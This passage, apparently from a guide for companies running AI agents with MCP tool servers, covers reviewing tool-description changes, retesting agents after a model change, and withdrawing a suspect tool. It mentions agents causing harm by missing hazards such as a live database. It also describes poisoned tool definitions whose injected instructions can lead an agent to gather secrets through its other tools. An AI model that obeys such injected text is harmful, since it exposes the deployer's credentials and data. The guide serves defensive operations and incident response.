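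Monitoring should also cover ordinary mistakes. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in the collection by Wang and colleagues, 62 involved no attacker. Typically, an agent did its task but missed a hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, placed directly after a tool's output, reduced harm for all five models. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the harm rate between 83% and 98%. If monitoring shows that an agent keeps making the same mistake, a specific warning at the point where the mistake occurs is worth trying before a general instruction to be careful.

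### The review load for 40 servers

Bharti's figures on the official registry allow a first estimate of how many description changes a company with 40 servers would have to review. Over 30 days, 3.32% of servers had a description change, which would be 1.3 of the 40. If changes are independent across servers, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 40 will have a change in a given month. Counting repeated changes to the same server, the registry had 2.04 description changes per 1,000 servers per day, which would be 2.4 a month for 40 servers. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take a little over an hour a month.

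This estimate assumes that the company's servers resemble the registry average and that half an hour is enough. It also assumes that tool definitions change as often as the short registry text. This is almost certainly wrong, because a server may have dozens of tools with much longer definitions.

The releases that Ameur and colleagues studied give a second estimate. The 39 servers had 2,004 changed definitions and 907 new tools in 21 months, or about 3.6 changes and additions per server per month. For 40 servers, that is 142 a month, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 12 hours. The sample favours popular servers under active development. The true rate for such servers could be higher, because the sample leaves out some releases and some servers may not have existed for the whole period.

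A reviewer would have far fewer than 142 separate decisions to make. One server in the study added the same two inputs to 37 tools, and a reviewer could read that change once. A company with 40 actively maintained servers that pins its packages and updates each server at most monthly would have no more than 40 sets of differences to review a month, and many would be empty. It could reasonably reserve one or two working days a month for this, then adjust after the first quarter.

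Bharti recommends a new check whenever the hash of the text changes and a regular sweep of every server. A deployer's sweep should cover what the hash misses: the code, the provider's list of subprocessors, the owner of the domain, the agent's other tools, and whether anyone still needs the tool. Six months is a sensible interval for tools that receive business data or modify records, and a year for internal tools with little access. These intervals are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured which works best.

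If there isn't time to review every tool, past behaviour can help decide which to review first. Kraishan found that servers which had changed their description or address while keeping the same identifiers had almost three times the odds of a serious scanner finding. But servers without such a history still need to be reviewed, because most new changes come from servers that haven't changed before.

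An agent also needs retesting when its model changes, even if every tool stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran 63 of their tests on a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same tests. A deployer that moves to a cheaper model could see more harm.

### Withdrawing a tool

Suppose the firewall reports that Tallybrook's installed server has tried to contact an unknown host. The wholesaler doesn't yet know whether this is an attack, a fault or an undisclosed service. It should withdraw the tool before investigating, because it can easily do without the bank check.

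To disable a tool, the administrator blocks it at the proxy, stops the running server and removes the launch command from every machine. Removing the package from a registry is not enough, because installed copies keep working, as they did with postmark-mcp. The administrator also ends open conversations that had the tool's definition in their context and checks any memory or summaries the agent saved from them, because poisoned text there can keep affecting the model after the server is gone. Before deleting anything, someone saves the package, the current definition and the logs.

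The wholesaler asks Tallybrook to cancel its key, because deleting the local copy wouldn't stop a thief from using it. It also replaces every password or key that the server's process could read. If the tool's definition had contained injected instructions, the agent might have used its other tools to collect secrets, so the wholesaler would also need to replace the logins for the mailbox and the invoice system.

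The search for affected sessions needs a start date. If the definition changed, the search starts from the last listing that matched the approved hash. If the installed code was at fault, it starts from the date the company installed that version. For a remote service there may be no reliable date, in which case the search has to go back to the approval. The search should include every session in which the model received the definition, even if the agent never called the tool, because a poisoned description can make the agent misuse other tools. In the wholesaler's case the model receives only the wrapper's definition, so only the sessions that used the bank check need to be searched.

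For each of those sessions, the company needs to know what data left its systems and what people did with the tool's answers. A false "match" could have led staff to accept a fraudster's account. The accounts team therefore holds any unpaid invoices for which staff relied on the check, and phones the suppliers again before releasing the invoices.

The tool's owner then notifies the accounts staff, the security team, Tallybrook, and any supplier whose details may have leaked. The company's lawyers decide whether it must also inform a regulator. If the package itself is malicious, reporting it to npm and the MCP registry can protect other users. The wholesaler marks the approval record as withdrawn, with the date and the reason, so that nobody reinstalls the tool under the old approval. If Tallybrook later explains the connection and repairs the package, the tool goes through another full review.
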